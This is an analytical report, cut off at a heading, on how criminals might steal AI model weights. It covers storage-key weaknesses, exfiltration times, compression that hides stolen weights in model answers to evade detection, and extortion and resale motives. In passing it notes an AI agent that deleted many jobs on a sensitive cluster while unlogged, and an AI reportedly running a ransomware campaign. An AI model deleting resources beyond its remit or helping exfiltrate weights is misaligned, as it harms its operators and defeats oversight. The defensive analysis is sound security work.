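Some of those data centres belong to other companies. In February 2026, Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, and had separate versions for the US government on Amazon's classified clouds. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies must cover any spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those three companies are hard targets for ordinary criminals, but the safety of a model's weights also depends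 on every smaller company that hosts them. Anthropic requires partners that deploy its models to have equivalent security controls.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's summary, notes that Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality. Anthropic is also building its own data centres, and in October it added goals for their physical security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

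Copies may also exist on employees' own machines. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that researchers' hardware and laptops sometimes still held weights, although she expected this to become less common. She co-leads a group that wants American developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. A copy on a laptop would be the easiest for an ordinary criminal to steal, since the infostealer that took the login may already be running on the same machine. Such a copy is more likely to be of a small research model than a frontier one.

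Outside evaluators and contractors can usually do their work through an interface, without a copy of the weights. This limited the damage in an April 2026 case, when contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, then among its most capable. They had access to that model for roughly two weeks, and Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They got free use of the model but not its weights. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

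### Storage at smaller clouds

Many companies keep model files in object storage, a cloud service that holds files in "buckets" and releases them to any program with a valid key. Other providers imitate Amazon's version, S3. Wiz's *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds* compared S3 with six rivals in 2026 and found weaker controls at all six. InfoQ's *S3 Compatibility Doesn't Guarantee S3-Level Security* (2026) calls the six "neoclouds", meaning newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The term fits Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda better than Cloudflare or DigitalOcean.

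| Service | Can the customer limit what a key does? | Can the service log who reads each file? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Yes, by action, bucket and network location | Yes, but off by default |
| Cloudflare | Yes, by action, bucket and network address | No |
| DigitalOcean | Yes, to reading specific buckets | Yes |
| Nebius | Partly, for example to reading only | Yes |
| Crusoe | No | No |
| Lambda | No | No |
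| Vultr | No | No |

For model weights, the most useful limit on a key is network location, since a key that works only from the company's own network is of little use on a criminal's computer. Making a key read-only doesn't stop a thief who just wants to copy files. Of the six providers, Wiz found the network limit only at Cloudflare. If a key leaked from a customer of Crusoe, Lambda or Vultr, the customer would have no storage logs showing whether anyone had used it to download a model.

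Leaked keys for these services are also harder to spot. When an Amazon key appears in public code on GitHub, an automatic process restricts it, but Wiz found no similar process for the six rivals. Keys from Vultr and Lambda have no distinctive prefix, so scanning tools tend to miss them, though criminals who scan for keys may miss them too.

Wiz compared the features each cloud offers but didn't check who stores models there or what protection those customers add, so the comparison doesn't show that weights on smaller clouds are easy to steal. A company can encrypt its files before uploading them or keep them on disks attached to the machines it rents. Amazon's customers can also lack a record of who read their files, since they have to switch on read logs and pay for them. Five of the six rivals say they encrypt stored files, which protects against somebody who steals the disks but not against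 somebody with a valid key, because the service decrypts the files for anyone who has one.

### Approval by two people

The best way to keep a stolen login from exposing the weights is to give few people permission to read them. RAND pointed out that most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the complete files, so most staff can use interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, like the research tools Anthropic planned in 2024.

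A company can require the people who do need access to get a second person's approval. By May 2025 Anthropic was using the approval system from the same plans. A thief with one employee's login would have to deceive or compromise a second employee, and the request would create a record.

Approvals work only if the approver pays attention. Anthropic has described this problem with staff who review commands that its coding agent wants to run. Their reviews appeared weak even against simple disguises, probably because almost every command they see is harmless. Requests to read model weights should be much rarer and get more thought, but a busy colleague might still approve a plausible one. Automated systems leave another gap, because a machine that restarts at night has to load the weights without waking anybody. Some software therefore presumably has standing permission to read them, and an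 intruder who takes over that software gets the same access.

Anthropic lets only approved, company-managed devices sign in to systems that contain weights, and its sensitive systems reject operations from outside approved network locations. A criminal who had bought an employee's password could not use it to reach the weights from his own computer. He would have to work through the employee's computer, where Anthropic allows only pre-approved software to run.

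Other developers have said less than Anthropic. Google's and OpenAI's published plans mention similar controls, and OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to stored research weights required more than one person's approval. Even Anthropic's list is incomplete, because its August 2026 report repeats the ten controls but hides caveats on six of them, and ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers had almost reached SL2 and were working towards SL3, though some were well below that. This estimate was informal and is now well over a year old.

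### How long does a terabyte take?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it takes about 22 hours, so a thief who starts on Friday evening could still finish over the weekend, before anyone returns to the office.

A limit on outgoing traffic stretches this out. The times below assume that the thief can use the entire allowance without interruption.

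| Files | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits | 10 megabits | 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| Kimi K3 as published (1.56 terabytes) | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days | 144 days |
| 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes (14 gigabytes) | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | 3 hours | 31 hours |
| A customer's adaptation of a model (100 megabytes) | 1 second | 8 seconds | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |

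Traffic limits therefore protect large models much better than small ones. A cap that delays the theft of a frontier model by three months would delay the theft of a small one by little more than a day. The adaptation, the kind of file that customers of a company like Fireworks often own, would take only minutes to steal.

A company can't easily set a very low cap on outgoing data from machines that serve the public, because they have to send answers. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes, the total is 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of a 1-terabyte model. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of this traffic would need about 33 days to copy them out. Research storage doesn't serve customers, so a company can cap its outgoing data much more tightly.

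A cap on internet traffic only delays the theft, so somebody has to notice and cut the connection. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to make them so low that a thief would have great difficulty finishing before being detected. In February 2026, it made the more modest claim that the limits made a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". It has not published the speeds. A cap on internet traffic does not prevent copying within the same cloud, so Anthropic blocks staff and software from writing weights to storage outside its control. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research systems could send data only to a list of approved internet destinations.

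Monitoring can fail even where controls are strict. Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent was working for an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. This monitoring covers AI agents and is separate from network alarms, but an intruder who took over such an agent and only read files would have left much less to notice.

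The strictest limit is to disconnect the machines altogether. RAND considered this difficult for commercial models, which have to be available online. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It has since built prototypes, and in October it said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### Can a thief shrink the weights first?

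The copying times above assume that the thief doesn't compress the files. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far an attacker could compress them. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can compress a model much more because he can repair the damage later with further training.

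The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They then retrained each model briefly and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Original | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
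| Qwen2-7B | Original | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 48.5% |

According to the paper's summary, attackers could achieve 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs". The smaller model came close to the lower figure when it was compressed from 16 bits to 1.15, and its score fell by only 1.6 points. However, it became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, almost half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may be because it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model.

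Evidence for compression of 100 times or more is limited. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a larger model, might shrink 160 times, because its compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, but they didn't fully test whether it still worked. They also didn't test any model on the long programming or research tasks that make a frontier model valuable, where small errors could add up.

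How much the weights can shrink also depends on how many bits each parameter already uses. A trillion parameters at one byte each would shrink about sevenfold at 1.15 bits, to 144 gigabytes. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying them would take 32 hours instead of nine days. Kimi K3's published files already use only about 4.5 bits per parameter, so the same method would shrink them about fourfold. A company that sets a traffic limit should still assume that a thief can take a usable copy several times smaller than the original.

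Brown and colleagues modelled a theft from a service like GPT-4. They assumed that the attacker already controlled a server and could read the weights, but had to hide them in the model's answers to up to 200,000 accounts. The time needed is the size of the copy, after any compression, divided by the data the attacker can hide each day. With their upper estimates, and users who receive text and one image a day, a full-size copy would take about 118 days, and one compressed to 1/32 of that size would take under four. If the service sent only text, even the compressed copy would take about six months.

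These times assume compression to half a bit per parameter, slightly beyond the level at which the smaller model lost eight points. The chance of success depends even more on how alert the company is. Brown and colleagues assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, a 118-day theft using only the company's own compression would succeed 89% of the time. If the daily chance were 5%, the 118-day theft would almost always fail, but one lasting under four days would still succeed about 83% of the time. These estimates don't account for the possibility that sending data faster makes detection more likely.

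An attacker who can do all this has far more skill and patience than the criminals considered here. These criminals could manage simple compression, but the repair takes training experience and more computing power than running the finished model.

The researchers also tested three defences. One was retraining a model to make its weights harder to compress, which raised the compressed size or error by only 3% to 10%. Another regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way around this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model at once was much harder.

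The researchers preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where a copy existed. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip, and the code survived further training. They tried it on one layer and did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't prevent a theft, but a company could use it to identify which of its many copies leaked.

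### Encryption while the model runs

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit between machines, but chips need the decrypted weights to run calculations. Anyone who fully controls the machine can normally read them at that point. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by using special hardware to keep the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. A separate system releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves that it is running approved software.

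Encrypting the weights so that only approved software can decrypt them would be particularly useful when a developer's model runs on somebody else's computers. A criminal with an administrator's login at the host would find only encrypted files. He could still get the weights through a flaw in the approved software, or with an account that can change which software is approved.

There is little public evidence that developers protect their weights this way. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas that need progress, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development. By April it had chosen two other projects, and its ten published controls do not include the technique.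 OpenAI argued in 2024 for extending such protection to AI chips, and in August 2026 it promised better encryption of weights without saying which kind. Either company may use confidential computing more than it discloses.

### Running the copy

A thief who gets the files out needs enough memory to hold them. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. At an illustrative price of $5 per chip per hour, the server would cost $960 a day to rent, so the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation would pay for about ten days.

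The thief also needs software that matches the model's architecture. Standard free programs can run most adapted open-weight models, but a closed model may depend on the developer's own code. That code is often easier to steal than the weights, as the break-ins at NovelAI and Nvidia suggest. A thief who can't run the model may still sell or publish it, so failure at this stage is less reassuring for the victim.

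### Where a criminal would normally fail

An ordinary criminal with a stolen login would most likely be stopped before he could read the weights at a frontier developer with controls like those Anthropic describes. Most employees' accounts lack permission to read them, the login should not work from the criminal's own computer, and a second person has to approve access. Ransomware gangs sometimes take over an employee's computer and deceive the employee's colleagues, so a patient gang might get further. The gang would then have to move a terabyte or more past traffic limits and alarms. A criminal would have a better chance if he came across a copy outside these controls, such as a forgotten checkpoint or a model on a researcher's laptop.

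Most of these barriers may be missing at a small host or start-up. One storage key can let someone read every model, with no second approval and no record of the download. The files may be small enough to copy in minutes and run on a single rented chip. The intruders at Fireworks, a much larger company, seem to have reached some customers' unfinished models after misusing internal credentials. A small host may also hold a closed model under licence. The developer's approval system does not protect that copy unless the contract extends it to the host.

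For many small companies, the main protection against a criminal with the right key may be that he sees no way to make money from the weights.

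## Why would a criminal want model weights?

A criminal who has stolen model weights can demand a ransom for them, sell them, charge people to use the model or publish the files for fame. Extortion is the most practical choice for an ordinary criminal, because it takes no special hardware and he already knows who might pay. But stolen accounts are usually an easier way to make money from AI, so few criminals have a good reason to set out to steal weights. An intruder who finds weights while looking for something else has more reason to take them, because he has already done most of the work needed to steal them.

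| Way to profit | Who pays | What the thief needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | The developer, or a company that adapted or hosts the model | Proof that he has the files | The victim refuses and calls the police |
| Sale to a competitor | A rival AI developer | A contact willing to risk prosecution | The rival reports the offer |
| Sale to a state | An intelligence service, perhaps through a broker | A trusted contact and a safe way to receive money | The buyer underpays, or is an undercover agent |
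| Selling use of the model | Subscribers | Hardware, working software and customers | Free models and stolen accounts undercut him |
| Publication | Nobody | A file-sharing site | He earns nothing and attracts the police |

### Extortion

A criminal can use stolen weights to extort the company by sending it a sample of the files and threatening to publish the rest. He doesn't have to understand the model, run it or find a buyer.

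Thieves have repeatedly tried to make money from stolen video game source code. In February 2021, CD Projekt refused to negotiate with attackers who had copied the code of Cyberpunk 2077. The attackers opened an auction at $1 million and claimed to have found a buyer, but nobody has confirmed a sale. In January 2023, Riot Games refused to pay a $10 million ransom for stolen code from League of Legends.

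A 2021 theft from Electronic Arts began much as a theft of weights might. The intruders told the news site Motherboard that they started with a session token they bought for $10. They copied 780 gigabytes of data, about four-fifths the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, and hoped to sell it for $28 million. The Record reported that they found no buyer because other criminals had little use for source code. Electronic Arts wouldn't pay either, so the thieves published the files.

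Such cases often become public because the victim refused to pay, and a company that paid quickly might never appear in the news. But broader figures also suggest that most victims refuse. In Verizon's data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, and Help Net Security reports that payments have continued to decline.

Victims are probably even less likely to pay when the thief has only copied files. A ransomware victim may pay to get its systems working again, but the victim of a simple theft gets only a promise that the thief will delete his copy. Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortionists, reported that 19% paid in such cases in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 23% overall. In July 2026, the Swiss train maker Stadler Rail publicly rejected a demand for more than $12.3 million, according to the security consultancy S-RM (2026). Stadler said the thieves had only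 technical data and that production had not stopped.

An AI developer might have stronger reasons to pay a ransom than a train maker. If it has judged that its model could help someone build a weapon, it has to worry about the public as well as its own business. A theft could also put more pressure on a developer that is raising money. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion when it disclosed its second break-in. A company in that position may be more worried about a scandal than about paying a ransom.

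Paying a thief not to leak stolen weights can't guarantee that the thief has no other copy. In 2024, the owner of Change Healthcare, an American payment processor, paid $22 million after a ransomware attack, and a second group then demanded more money over the same data. A developer that paid would still have to plan for a leak, so a large company with good legal advice would probably refuse.

Smaller companies may be easier to extort, particularly if they keep no backups. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes ransomware that searches for and encrypts about 180 types of file, including most common formats for model weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* calls the ransomware's operator the first documented case of a language model running a ransomware campaign from start to finish.

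Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's adapted model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time. A victim with no backup might therefore save money by paying the median ransom in Verizon's data, just under $140,000. Clark works for Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks. The machine attacked was probably a decoy, since he mentions text that someone had planted there. He found no sign that the attacker copied any data, and the ransomware had no way to send files out.

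This was an attempt to encrypt weights, which is no threat to a leading developer with many copies. But it shows that at least one extortionist already thinks victims would pay for model files. Anyone who can encrypt a file can usually read it too, so a similar attacker could copy small models before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies.

### Selling to a competitor

A rival developer has the hardware and staff to use stolen weights, but it would take a serious legal risk by buying them. In 2006, three people tried to sell Coca-Cola's trade secrets to Pepsi. Pepsi warned Coca-Cola, and the FBI arrested the sellers. A developer would face less risk in a country that doesn't cooperate with police in the victim's country.

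The rival might also learn less than it hoped. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. He makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, because the thief could question the model about them. A commenter on the post doubted that this would work.

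The buyer couldn't safely offer the stolen model to the public either. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into a suspected competitor's service to see whether the model there reacts. The buyer could still use the stolen model privately to train its own, without the limits and account bans that distillers face when they use a public service. But the buyer can already get part of that benefit by distilling through fraudulent accounts, without dealing with a thief.

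A specialised model from a small company may be easier to sell than a frontier model, because the company's direct competitors could run it cheaply and fewer people would recognise it. But it would sell for much less.

### Selling to a state

A state buyer could have the computers and engineers that the thief lacks. Banerjee suggests that some governments might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but he doubts the figure. Free models may be only a couple of months behind, a state would struggle to make money by selling access, and its researchers would learn little from the weights. He also assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would be interested. That leaves very few buyers, and the thief can't easily get them to bid against one another.

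In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weight security, gave a higher figure of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, based on what a company spends to produce the weights. A buyer would save roughly that much if it would otherwise have trained an equally good model. A thief could expect to get much less, because he has few possible customers and can't enforce a contract.

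Hacking tools are a useful comparison because states do buy them from private sellers. In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing the company's hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, but Williams received about $1.3 million, less than 4% of that. At the same ratio, weights that cost $200 million to produce would bring the thief about $7 million.

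One case isn't enough to establish a price, and Williams was an insider with years of relevant experience. But $7 million would still be an enormous return for a criminal who spent $10,000 on the break-in. A sale to a state could therefore be tempting at well under $100 million, if the thief can arrange one.

Selling stolen weights to a government is difficult for a criminal without contacts. He has to prove that the files are genuine without handing over enough to be useful, and he can't prove that he hasn't kept a copy to sell elsewhere. A government that learns how he got in might use the same route itself instead of paying him. He also risks making his offer to an undercover police officer.

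A state with money to spend may prefer bribing an employee to buying the weights from an unknown hacker. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who is 98% confident that each of 50 employees with full access to the weights would stay honest. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Nevo chose 98% as an illustration, not as an estimate of how many employees would refuse a bribe.

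### Selling use of the model

A thief could also keep the weights and charge people to use the model. The customers would probably be people the developer won't serve. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found that buyers of stolen access included organisations in sanctioned countries and people whom AI companies had banned. Criminals who want a model without safety filters might also pay.

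The thief's main running cost is hardware. Renting eight B300 chips, enough for a trillion-parameter model, would cost $28,800 for 30 days at an illustrative price of $5 per chip per hour. The total would be $17,280 at $3 and $46,080 at $8.

A criminal who resells stolen accounts doesn't pay for the computing, because the victim does. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) identifies the reseller that charged about $60 a month as Jet Night, and puts the typical price of a legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250. Suppose such a reseller has to buy ten logins a month at $439 each, the average price of access to a company in early 2026. Some resellers would pay less because they find keys in public code.

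| | Serving a stolen model | Reselling stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for 30 days | $28,800 | Paid by the victims |
| Buying access | The cost of the original theft | $4,390 for ten logins |
| Subscribers needed at $60 a month | 480 | 74 |
| Left over with 1,000 subscribers | $31,200 | $55,610 |
| Cost of more capacity | Another $28,800 per server | Another stolen login |

By these figures, the stolen model could make a profit, so the rent alone wouldn't deter a thief who could find enough customers. But the figures overstate the profit because they leave out the cost of the theft and of paying a skilled person to keep the model running. One server might also be overloaded by 1,000 subscribers with unlimited use.

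The reseller can also offer far more computing. Duggan mentions a case in which someone used a nonprofit's stolen key for about $600,000 of model use over three weeks. That is roughly $28,600 a day, almost as much as the thief's server would cost for a month. The comparison isn't exact, because AI companies charge more than their hardware costs and security companies usually publicise large cases. Still, Google concluded that Jet Night depended on stolen keys to make a profit, which suggests that a similar service would struggle if it had to pay for its own computing.

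Access through a stolen account is more likely to be interrupted than access to a stolen model. Jet Night, for example, posted notices of outages on its Telegram channel. A company that rents the thief a server to run a stolen model could still close the thief's account.

A thief might avoid the hardware bill by using somebody else's cloud account. Muncaster reports that Google saw LLMjackers use stolen access to set up chips as well as to call models, and Duggan describes attackers who ran a model on cloud projects they had linked to victims' billing. But a large server adds almost $1,000 a day to a victim's bill, so the access may not last long, and the thief would have to upload a terabyte again each time he switched accounts.

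Banerjee argues that thieves can't profit from running a public service on stolen weights because the developer has more chips and lower costs. He is thinking of a state such as Russia selling to customers who could go to the developer instead. Banned and sanctioned customers can't, so his argument is weaker for a small criminal service that sells to them. But resellers of stolen accounts already serve those customers cheaply, which makes the business unattractive.

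### Publishing for reputation

Publishing the weights takes little more than an internet connection, but it brings in no money. A thief might do it for fame, for amusement or because he believes that AI models should be free. Banerjee mentions ideological hackers who might publish a model on principle. This motive deserves attention despite the lack of profit, because the known leaks of NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral models all ended with free copies.

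Publishing stolen weights can also support extortion. A gang that never carries out its threats will find it harder to frighten the next victim, so it may leak the weights if a developer refuses to pay. The gang earns nothing from that model but may collect more from later victims.

A thief who wants credit has to let others identify him, at least by his online name. The hacking group Lapsus$ enjoyed publicity, and in 2023 a London court found that two of its teenage members had taken part in its attacks.

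### Why most criminals would look elsewhere

Free models reduce the value of stolen ones. Instead of stealing a model, a criminal could download Kimi K3, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and run it on the same kind of rented server. Theft would pay only if customers would spend enough extra for a better model. The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months, so a stolen model's advantage shrinks while the thief arranges a sale or gets the software to work.

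Anyone can now download a model close to the frontier, which makes it harder to believe Nevo's 2024 claim that stolen weights might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He also argued that the arrival of a better model doesn't make a dangerous one safe, which is still true. But the damage a thief could do with stolen weights raises their price only if a buyer wants to do that kind of damage and can't do it with a free model.

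Stolen accounts let criminals use most of the best models without their weights. The exceptions are models that a developer keeps to itself or shares with only a few chosen customers. *anthropic restricts mythos while openai launches gpt 54 cyber* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from public release. Contractors with a stolen key still used a version of it. A model that only the developer's own staff can use may have no customer accounts to steal. Banerjee thinks such a model would be particularly valuable if it could speed up AI research, but an ordinary criminal does no AI research and would need to find a buyer who does.

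A famous stolen model would also be dangerous to own. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021 disrupted fuel supplies in the eastern United States, American authorities recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom, and the gang responsible said it was shutting down. Many governments would want to find the thief of a frontier model, and fewer criminals would want to deal with him. Stolen customer records are much easier to sell because there are many buyers and each batch attracts little attention.

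A criminal planning his next attack has strong reasons not to target model weights. He could extort the developer without running the model, but he could extort almost any other company without having to get past an AI developer's defences. A state could use the weights, but he can't count on finding one that would buy them.

### Weights found by chance

These objections matter much less to an intruder who comes across weights while looking for something else. He has already broken in, so copying the weights may take only a little more time and add only a little risk. Even a small chance of a ransom or a sale could make that worthwhile.

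The Fireworks intruders may be an example. They reached unfinished models, but 杨 says they were after access tokens to resell.

An intruder who isn't looking for weights is most likely to take them if the model is small. He may copy a whole folder in minutes without noticing that it contains weights, but copying a terabyte takes hours, so he would need a reason to wait. Intruders are also more likely to recognise weights than they were a few years ago. The ransomware that Clark examined already searches for common model formats, and other criminals could use its list of formats to decide what to copy.

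Banerjee says many less capable attackers might one day steal weights, but he isn't worried about them because states would be worse. His ranking of the harm each could do with a model is reasonable, but it doesn't show that criminals are unlikely to steal one. He also treats the two groups as separate, when a criminal could sell to a state. A government that would never have risked breaking into an American AI company might still buy a copy from someone who had.

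## How likely is a theft by ordinary criminals?

Nobody has published a figure for how often criminals steal model weights, and there are too few known cases to calculate one. As a rough estimate, the chance that ordinary criminals steal weights from any of the ten leading AI developers is about 1% a year, but other plausible assumptions give answers from 0.01% to more than 20%. Thefts from smaller companies are probably more common, perhaps about one a year in total. Foreign governments are more likely than criminals to steal a leading model, but criminals are probably the main threat to the weights of smaller companies.

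### What RAND's experts thought criminals could do

The closest thing to published odds is a set of scores from 2024, in which RAND rated 38 attack methods from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores below are for attacks on logins, software and carelessly stored files.

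| Method | OC1 (amateurs) | OC2 (lone professionals) | OC3 (syndicates and insiders) | OC4 (leading state groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving people | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gaining wider access after getting in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw the victim could have patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Exploiting a reported flaw that has no full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
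| Finding and exploiting a zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Taking advantage of wrong settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding a less secure copy of the files | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Criminals have a good chance of success with the methods they already use most. A lone professional (OC2) has a 60% to 80% chance with deception or an unpatched flaw, and a 40% to 60% chance with exposed credentials. From OC2 to OC3, the chance of success rises most for finding zero-days and gaining wider access, although the rise for wider access may partly reflect that OC3 includes insiders, who start with access.

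RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so these scores are not the odds of stealing a model. The experts also had to imagine an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. RAND later reported that most frontier developers might already follow the practices that the lower security levels require, so the scores probably overstate a criminal's chances against those developers, though they may be about right for a start-up.

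Multiplying the scores for each step doesn't give the odds of a theft either. Each score is already meant to account for whether the attacker can carry out any earlier steps the method depends on, so multiplying would count some of the difficulty twice.

The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about digital attacks than about bribery or physical break-ins. The figures for criminals are therefore the more dependable part of the table, but the experts may have agreed less than they appeared to. According to RAND, most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and in later rounds they reacted to draft scores that RAND showed them. RAND set the final numbers by judging where opinion centred, not by calculating averages.

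RAND says that eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible below OC4 but feasible at or above it, though its table of scores has nine. One of the nine is a military takeover, which only OC5 attackers would have much hope of carrying out. Others include getting a spy hired and planting a weakness in a security product. "Infeasible" means a score of 1, which still allows up to a 20% chance of success. At least some OC3 attackers could use the remaining 29 methods, and a lone professional in OC2 could use 15 of them.

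### An estimate for the leading developers

The scores describe what happens when somebody attacks, but not how often anybody does. A yearly estimate also needs the number of break-ins and what the intruders do once inside. One way to build it is to multiply five numbers:

thefts a year = companies × break-ins per company per year × chance of reaching the weights × chance of trying to copy them × chance of getting a usable copy out

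A break-in here means that an ordinary criminal gains usable access to a company's internal systems, for example through an employee's account. Reaching the weights means gaining permission to read the complete files. Every input in the table is an assumption, not a measurement.

| Assumed input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Break-ins per company per year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
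| Chance of reaching the weights | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Chance of trying to copy them | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of getting a copy out | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Thefts a year** | **0.0001** | **0.0135** | **0.25** |

In the middle case, criminals break into the ten companies three times a year in total. They reach the weights in one break-in out of 20, or 0.15 times a year. They try to copy the weights in three out of ten of those cases, and three out of ten attempts succeed. That gives 0.0135 thefts a year, or about one every 74 years.

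The high case gives one theft every four years on average. Some years would have more than one, so the chance of at least one in a given year is slightly below 25%, or about 22% if thefts happen independently (1 − e^(−0.25)). They may not, because a break-in at one shared supplier can expose several companies at once, as it did at Fireworks. The average number of thefts would then be the same, but they would fall in fewer years, so the chance in a given year would be lower than 22%.

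The high estimate is 2,500 times the low one. The next table changes one assumption at a time from the middle case to show which matters most.

| Input changed | Thefts a year at its low value | Thefts a year at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins per company | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| Chance of reaching the weights | 0.0027 | 0.027 |
| Chance of trying | 0.0045 | 0.0225 |
| Chance of getting a copy out | 0.0045 | 0.0225 |

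The estimate varies tenfold with the number of break-ins and tenfold with the chance that an intruder reaches the weights. The second probably matters more, because its true range may be wider than that. The chance might be below one in 1,000 if second-person approval and device checks work as Anthropic describes, but it could be far above one in ten if a researcher has left a checkpoint in ordinary shared storage. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth at any given company, but the company can at least count its break-ins and check how far each intruder got.

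If the three cases are equally likely, the expected rate is about 0.088 thefts a year. That is more than six times the middle figure, and nearly all of it comes from the high case. To judge whether this risk deserves attention, it is therefore more useful to check whether the high case is realistic than to refine the middle one.

The ten companies won't share the risk equally either. If nine protect their weights well and one does not, most of the expected thefts will be from that one, and a criminal looking for an easy way in is more likely to find one there.

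### An estimate for hosts and start-ups

Many more companies hold the private weights of less capable models, such as a specialised model or a customer's adaptation of an open-weight one. Nobody has counted these companies. The following estimate assumes there are 500, and its other inputs are also guesses.

| Assumed input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 500 | 500 | 500 |
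| Break-ins per company per year | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of reaching the weights | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of trying to copy them | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of getting a copy out | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Thefts a year** | **0.0075** | **1.2** | **30** |

The middle case assumes fewer break-ins per small company than per leading developer, because a small company has fewer employees whose logins can leak. It also assumes that an intruder at a small company is four times as likely to reach the weights, since one storage key may give access to everything. The intruder is less likely to want the weights, but can often copy them in minutes if he does.

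The middle estimate, 1.2 thefts a year, is almost 90 times the estimate for the leading developers, mostly because it covers 50 times as many companies. A typical small company's risk is only about 0.24% a year, compared with 0.135% for a leading developer, so the owner of a start-up could reasonably worry more about ransomware.

### What the lack of known cases can rule out

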